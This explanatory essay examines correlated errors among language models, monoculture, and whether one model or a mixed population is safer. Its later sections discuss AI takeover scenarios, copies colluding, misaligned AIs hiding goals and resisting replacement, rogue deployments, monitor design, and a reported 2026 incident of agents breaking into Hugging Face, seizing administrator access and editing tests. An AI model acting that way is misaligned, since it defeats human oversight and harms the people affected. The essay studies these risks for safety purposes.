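The Metaculus users' forecasts give a rough idea of how much unpredictable outcomes contribute to the correlation between the models' errors. Their combined forecast had a mean squared error of 0.084, so the unpredictable part of the outcomes was probably no larger than that. The models' errors were about twice as large, between 0.161 and 0.183. Unpredictable outcomes alone would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.5 at most. The rest must come from shared bias or shared ignorance. Ignorance may account for much of it, because the prompts contained only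 each question's title and background, while Metaculus users could follow the news.

Shared errors also make it harder to use one model to check another, because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine models as judges. They measured how similar two models are with

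similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is the probability that they would do so if they were independent but just as accurate. A similarity of 0 means they agree only as often as independent models would.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%.

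### Why models make the same mistakes

Spiro suggests that the companies' models err alike because they learn from much of the same internet text, go through similar training on human ratings, and nearly all use the transformer design. On the Hugging Face questions, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. Pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, so most of the agreement must have other causes.

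Goel and colleagues tested the effect of architecture with Falcon3 Mamba, which isn't a transformer. After instruction tuning, its similarity to Llama 3.1 8B was 0.07, compared with 0.17 for a transformer from the same Falcon family. They conclude that architecture probably matters less than training data and fine-tuning. But the Mamba model's similarity to Llama was less than half that of the Falcon transformer, so it may be worth testing more non-transformer models.

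Fine-tuning seems to make models more alike. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among models that had only been pre-trained, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. This shows that preference training makes one model's answers more repeatable, but not that it makes different companies' models more alike. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a developer wouldn't want to skip the training just to keep copies diverse.

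More accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in both leaderboards and in a third dataset, where models rated job applicants. On Helm, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. By the fitted formula, the figure would be about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

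The trend may partly come from the tests. As models improve, more of the questions they still get wrong are ones with a single very tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both gave the right answer would be marked as making the same error.

Size alone may have the opposite effect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, among models that differ only in their random seeds, disagreement makes up a growing share of the reducible loss as the models get larger. Both results could be right, because they measured how well models predict text before any fine-tuning, while the studies of shared mistakes mostly compared finished models on exam questions.

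### Shared blind spots or hard questions

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object that nobody can call models' agreement excessive without first deciding how much agreement to expect. The criticism applies partly to the earlier study of correlated errors that Garg worked on with Kim.

Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so their results would match on 58%. But suppose half the questions are easy, so each model has a 95% chance of getting them right, and half are hard, with a 45% chance. Even if the models answer each question independently, they will be both right or both wrong on 70.5% of questions. Someone who compared this with the 58% expected from their accuracies alone would calculate an error correlation of 0.30, although the models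 have nothing in common except that they find the same questions hard.

The same is true of wrong answers. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and of the models that get it wrong, 70% choose one and 15% choose each of the other two. When two models that err independently both get the question wrong, they will choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 33% if the wrong answers were equally popular.

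Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option, so it treats a wrong answer that most models choose as a feature of the question. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face, some excess agreement remained. It was more closely related to developer and model family than to the subjects that models were good at, which suggests that those models really do have something in common.

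This method can also hide shared blind spots, because researchers have to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, those models seemed not to share errors, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. Their shared errors became visible when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. The Helm models may likewise look independent only because they are all so alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

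The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to trust a vote needs to know the total error correlation, whatever causes it. In the example with easy and hard questions, one model is right 70% of the time and a vote among three is right 71% of the time. Because the models err independently on each question, a vote among a very large number of them would get almost every easy question right and almost every hard one wrong, so it would be right only 50% of the time.

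Someone choosing a model to add needs to know whether it tends to fail on the same questions as the existing ones. If every language model tends to fail on a question that most doctors can answer, adding a doctor helps but adding another company's model doesn't. Leaderboards that test only language models can't show which questions these are.

### Programs written by different people

Engineers faced the same problem before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. If the programs fail independently, the chance that most fail at once is tiny. Airbus controlled the flaps and slats on the A310's wings with two separately developed programs, which disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much.

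Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested, in the 1980s, whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every program on the same million random tests.

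Every program was right on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1% of tests, which is worse than any of them did, the chance of eight or more failing together on at least one of the million tests would have been about 1 in 5,000.

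Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. When they asked the students who wrote the programs which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. The students hadn't copied one another's code, so failures can be correlated without copying or a shared origin.

A vote can still help when failures are correlated. If eight of the 27 programs failed on a test, the other 19 could outvote them. But a system of three programs chosen at random from the 27 would have about a 20% chance of including at least two of those eight.

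Writing many versions of a program used to be too expensive for most software, since each one costs about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started trying this again now that language models can write programs cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

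### Choosing and training models that fail differently

A developer who wants models that fail in different ways could test many of them on the task and compare their errors. That requires questions with known answers, which the developer may not have. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared errors from the way models write.

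The researchers collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to compare them. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. To remove the effects of length and of how often each character appears, the researchers repeated the comparison with the contents of each response shuffled. The remaining similarity reflected the order and structure of the writing.

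Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and for differences in what the responses meant, and it weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used better measures of meaning. But they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are, which deals with part of Jo and colleagues' objection. They also compared pairs of models with one another, so the result doesn't depend on knowing how often independent models would agree.

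Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose groups of five models that would vote on answers. Per 100 questions, the chosen groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right ones, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for other groups of equally accurate models. The remaining questions had no majority. The improvement is small, but choosing models this way requires no extra training and no answer key for the task.

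Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether developers could instead train several models on the same data so that the models rarely all fail on the same case. For models that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who won't, they found that the answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose a small group of good borrowers makes up 1% of applicants. A random sample of 300 applicants has about a 5% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may reject the whole group. Training more models on the same sample won't help, because the sample contains nothing to distinguish these applicants from bad borrowers. Doubling the sample size would cut the chance of missing the group to about 0.24%.

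Other errors come from the random choices made during training. If most random seeds lead to the right answer for an applicant, then training with several seeds makes it unlikely that every model gets that applicant wrong. Let q be the chance that one training run gets the applicant wrong, and let r be the most often that a run with the same seed would classify them differently after training on a new sample. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for most samples, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

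(2q + √r)^k

For q = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the limit for five models is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. But keeping r that low can take a lot of data. A developer with that much data could often do better by training each model on a separate part of it, which makes the models' errors independent.

These proofs don't cover language models, but the distinction probably applies to them. If companies all train on similar web text, neither retraining a model with a new seed nor using a competitor's model is likely to supply facts missing from that text.

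### When everyone relies on one model

The main worry about *algorithmic monoculture*, where many organisations use the same algorithm, is that one unexpected fault could affect them all. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can be harmful under normal conditions, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaced.

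In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and which firm hires first is random. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm. Suppose there are three applicants and only one is good. The table shows how often each method puts the good applicant in each position.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own recruiter | 50% | 30% | 20% |
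| Shared algorithm | 55% | 27% | 18% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two applicants on the same list, and one of them gets the good applicant 82% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the second firm makes a fresh judgement, and the figure rises to 82.5%.

Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If the other firm uses its recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of getting the good applicant from 41.25% to about 44.6%. If the other firm uses the algorithm, switching raises the chance from about 39.6% to 41%. Both firms therefore switch, and both end up with 41% instead of 41.25%.

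The loss in this example is very small, and a much more accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much a similar hiring market can lose and finds no grave risk to overall welfare, though it doesn't settle the question for other models of monoculture. Even when the average loss is small, a good applicant the algorithm ranks last would be worse off if every firm used it.

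Kim and colleagues simulated this problem with real CVs and up to 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Random ranking is a poor baseline, though, because 20 perfect judges filling the same job would all choose the same quarter and reject the other 75%. The simulation therefore shows that the models' decisions are far from independent, but not how many of the rejections were mistakes.

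One faulty update can change every copy of a model at once. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality.

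OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked helpful on its own. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

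The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Running more copies of the update would not have revealed the problem, but comparing it with the previous version or another company's model might have, if someone had thought to look for sycophancy.

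By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

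## Whether a population of one model is more dangerous than a mixed one

OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic update within days because users noticed the fault and the model didn't resist. A misaligned model might hide its goals and resist replacement. People disagree about whether this danger is greater when most AI systems are copies of one model or when several separately trained models share the work.

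### The case against one model

Copies with the same parameters share the same flaws, so a single hostile prompt or unfamiliar situation can make every agent in a system fail at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse". Because the agents' answers still match, the failure looks like a consensus.

One misaligned system's failure could also trigger failures in others. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such a cascade in 2019. In his scenario, AI systems that seek influence behave well at first, because good behaviour earns them more responsibility. People correct the small failures they notice, and automation grows until society could not recover from many systems failing at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few systems misbehave. Their failures worsen the disturbance and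 put other systems in situations unlike their training, so those start to fail too. By then the systems gain more from keeping control than from cooperating, and people can't remove them.

Christiano's systems need not be copies of one model, but if they had similar goals, they could pool their resources and take control earlier. One reader objected that the most influential systems would police one another because they would have the most to lose from a collapse. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but this is unlikely because leaders have no good way to coordinate. Another reader pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Copies of one model would probably coordinate more easily than national leaders or warlords, given how readily copies made matching choices in the wiki game.

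Even without a cascade, a few models could make a great many decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. He counts each model as one mind, however many copies run. That makes sense for values that training gives to every copy, but less sense for decisions that depend on a copy's instructions. Alignment wouldn't remove the worry, because somebody would still have to choose the values.

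A population of copies may also lack dissenters. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the attack on Hugging Face, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that people check one another partly because each grows up separately. Copies with the same parameters and similar prompts are more like one person, so if one joins a conspiracy, the others probably will too.

### The case for one model

If all the copies run one model, developers have only one system to get right. Hubinger wanted developers to concentrate on aligning the first advanced system instead of counting on fixing problems later. Researchers would have to study each of five different models separately, and a fix for one might not work on another, since models can react very differently to the same training.

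Hubinger also expected less conflict between AIs. *Bargaining failure* happens when two parties would both do better with a deal but fight anyway. Suppose two AIs dispute control of 100 data centres, and a fight would destroy 20 of them. If each AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects to gain 0.7 × 80, or 56, by fighting. No division of the 100 gives both of them 56, so they fight. If they agreed on the odds, their expected gains from fighting would add up to only 80, and they could divide the 100 in a way that suited both.

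Copies that see the same evidence should make similar estimates, so they are less likely to fail in this way. But each copy has its own context, which may include information about its own strength that the other lacks. Companies may also train their copies to bargain for them, which could give the copies different standards of fairness.

Hubinger thought most of the bargaining risk came from misaligned AIs, which might carry out extreme threats that people would not. If all AIs are alike, aligned ones would never have to face misaligned ones. This argument depends on the AIs having similar goals. If every developer used the same flawed method and each got a model with a different unintended goal, the world would have both widespread misalignment and conflict.

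*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *miscoordination*, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from *conflict*, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and *collusion*, where agents cooperate when people don't want them to. Conflict seems more likely in a mixed population, and collusion seems more likely among copies of one model. The paper also warns that aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Companies mostly test their systems in isolation, so they could miss all three problems.

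### Three models, each with a one-in-five risk

Suppose three models are in wide use, and each has a 0.2 probability of being misaligned. If they are effectively the same model, the probability that all three are misaligned is 0.2, and otherwise none is. If their risks are independent, the probability that at least one is misaligned rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, but the probability that all three are falls to 0.2³, or 0.008.

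Models from different companies probably fall in between, because their developers use similar data and methods. Suppose half of each model's risk comes from a flaw that all three would share. The probability of that flaw is 0.1. If it is absent, each model has a separate 0.11 probability of being misaligned, so its total risk is still 0.2.

| How the risks are related | At least one misaligned | At least two | All three |
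|---|---|---|---|
| The models are alike | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Half the risk is shared | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| The risks are independent | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.008 |

The average number of misaligned models is 0.6 in every row. Mixing makes it more likely that some model is misaligned and less likely that all of them are.

Sharing half the risk gives a correlation of 0.44 between any two models. This happens to be close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured between different small models' wrong answers, but nobody knows whether misalignment is correlated to the same degree. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that using several alignment techniques at once helps only to the extent that they fail under different conditions.

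Which population is safer depends on whether one misaligned model is enough to cause a catastrophe. If it is, the first column gives the risk, and the models should be alike. If the aligned models can always stop the misaligned ones, the last column gives the risk, and the models should be as different as possible.

Reality is probably less clear-cut. Let c be the probability of catastrophe when some of the models are misaligned but not all, and assume that catastrophe is certain when all of them are. For independent models,

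risk = 0.008 + 0.48c

The risk from independent models equals the 0.2 risk from identical models when c, the chance that the aligned models fail to stop the misaligned ones, is 0.4. Independent models are therefore safer only if the aligned ones stop the misaligned ones more than 60% of the time. If half the risk comes from flaws the models share, the aligned ones must succeed more than 63% of the time. Shared flaws barely change this threshold, but they greatly reduce the benefit of mixing models. If c is 0.1, the risk is 0.06 with independent models and 0.13 with partly shared flaws.

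The threshold rises if concentrating on one model makes it safer. Suppose researchers who had only one model to study could halve its risk from 0.2 to 0.1. Three independent models, each with a risk of 0.2, would then be safer only if the aligned ones succeeded more than 81% of the time.

The value of c also depends on the kind of harm. A misaligned model that helped someone release an engineered virus might do most of the damage before any other model could respond. A model trying to take over a government or a company would need more time, and other models could notice and resist. A takeover could also be partial. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's scenario imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control.

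If one misaligned model is enough to cause a catastrophe, each additional design adds to the risk, because every design has to be aligned. Trying several designs is a common way to manage technical risk when only one has to succeed. The Manhattan Project, for example, developed two kinds of atomic bomb because its leaders weren't sure which would work.

### Whether there would be a warning

A *warning shot* is an early, limited harm that alerts people to a greater danger. Hubinger expects few or no warning shots from similar AIs that deliberately hide their goals.

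A misaligned AI that isn't sure it can win may still act early because it could lose its chance by waiting. Another misaligned AI with a different goal might act first, or the developer might replace the waiting AI with a model that has a different goal. If all the AIs have the same goal, neither event is much of a threat, so they can wait and act together at the best moment, when people can no longer recover.

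Shah listed five ways people might still get a warning. The table shows whether each researcher thought similarity would make it less likely.

| Source of the warning | Shah | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad | No | Unsure |
| A misaligned AI tries to deceive people and gets caught | No | Yes, because a joint attempt is harder to foil |
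| An AI facing replacement tries a plan that will probably fail | No | Yes, because its successor would probably share its goals |
| A person demonstrates that the AI is misaligned | No | No |
| Another AI demonstrates it | Yes | Yes |

This disagreement is partly about definitions. Hubinger counts only obvious harm from an AI in use, while Shah also counts a laboratory finding if it could convince most experts.

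Shah and Hubinger also disagree about how AI abilities will develop. Shah argued that Hubinger's prediction depends on a sudden jump in what AIs can do together, from hardly being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a successful takeover. If their joint ability grew gradually, some would try and fail along the way.

Kokotajlo replied that good judgement could have the same effect as a jump. He said three separate abilities could all improve gradually: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If AIs become good at deception and judgement first, they won't try to take over until they can succeed. Sailors planning a mutiny also keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, even though their strength grows gradually.

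Shah accepted that the first serious takeover attempt might succeed, but still expected smaller deceptions before it, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. People deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world. Kokotajlo answered that the company would probably shut such an AI down, so an AI with long-term plans would have a reason not to try.

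Shah then gave probabilities for different kinds of warning, assuming that abilities grow gradually and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs could cause that much damage:

- Minor damage, mostly to a company's reputation: 95%
- Harm comparable to a crime: 90%
- Great damage that makes headline news: 60%
- A failed attempt to take over the world: 20%

A mixed population should produce more warnings, because the first AI to act is likely to be the one that most overestimates its chances of success. If each of five misaligned models independently has a 10% chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Copies of one model would more often misjudge the situation together, but they wouldn't always do so, because they see different things. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that AI abilities are uneven, so a model may be excellent at one part of a plan and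 badly overestimate its ability at another.

### The July 2026 attack as a test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide some evidence on this dispute. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, yet they didn't wait to attack until they could win. Breaking into another company's systems is a crime when people do it, so the attack was at least a moderate warning on Shah's scale.

But the agents had little reason to wait, because they wanted to pass a test and each had a limited computing budget. Hubinger's argument is about AIs with lasting goals that they expect their successors to share. The attack therefore shows that a population of copies can give a warning, but not that a population with long-term goals would.

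This case also bears on Kokotajlo's argument, which depends on AIs learning discretion before they become dangerous. The agents could break into a company before they took much care to avoid human attention. On July 19, another group of agents gained administrator access to the computers they were running on. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that these agents were so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff noticed and soon shut them down.

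Cotra doubts that future agents will be so careless. She thinks that if the paper the agents read had described human reviewers instead of an automated grader, the agents would probably have worked just as hard to deceive people. The same models can give relationship advice, which draws on a good deal of knowledge about how people think.

Cotra thinks this may be the clearest warning of losing control of AI that people ever get. Earlier cases mostly involved one agent cheating on one task, for example by editing the tests for its own code. Compared with those cases from six months before, the attack felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is a personal impression, and it depends on what one thinks the remaining steps are.

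Cotra fears that the next step will be a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without permission or monitoring. In August 2026, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be able to set one up within six months. Such a group could try to recruit each new model as the company trained it, or tamper with the model's training data. If it succeeded, even separately trained models might come to serve the same goal.

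A warning helps only if people respond to it. Platformer reported that accounts of the attack revived discussion of whether lawmakers should do more to control the pace of AI development. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observed that AI policy seemed to be shifting, although little about the attack was new. But the subject hardly came up when OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman visited Congress, according to notes quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

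Altman also said that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model. Cotra considers this a mistake, because researchers can no longer repeat the test with one thing changed to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

### Making the population more diverse on purpose

Patel thought the attack strengthened the case for many kinds of models, since an agent with separately trained parameters might have reported it. Cotra was less hopeful about using open models as monitors, because they would be much less capable than the models they had to watch. That objection is weaker for models from rival leading companies, but a company may be reluctant to show its internal records to a competitor's model.

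Models with different parameters may still cooperate. Both OpenAI models took part in the attack, and mixing two models in the wiki game reduced collusion only modestly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that most multi-agent systems use a single base model because it is cheaper to maintain and easier to predict than a mix of models.

A larger drawback is that the additional models may be less safe. Suppose the best developer's model has a 0.2 probability of being misaligned, while two competitors take less care and their models each have a probability of 0.4. If the risks are independent, the probability that at least one model is misaligned rises to 0.71. The mixed population is then safer than copies of the best model only if the aligned models stop the misaligned ones more than 75% of the time. A government that wanted more variety would therefore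 have to consider how carefully each developer trains and tests its models, as well as the number of developers.

Using a different model only as a monitor largely avoids this drawback. A company could use copies of one model for the work and have another company's model read the copies' records. If the monitor could raise an alarm but do little else, it would add little danger, even if it was misaligned.

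Suppose each model again has a 0.2 probability of being misaligned, and an aligned monitor always catches a misaligned worker. If the monitor is another copy of the worker, either both are aligned or both are misaligned, so the probability of an undetected problem is 0.2. With an independent monitor, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and with half the risk shared, it is 0.11. If the independent monitor is weaker and catches only half of the misaligned workers when it is aligned, the probability is 0.12. Even a fairly weak independent monitor could therefore be worth having.

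The investigators of the July attack had no such independent reader, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in it. They don't think the model deliberately held anything back, but Cotra said they would have found it very hard to tell if it had.

Cotra also suggested that the United States and China could jointly train a separate, open model, with both sides checking how it was made. The model would then inspect their AI projects and report whether each was keeping to an agreement.
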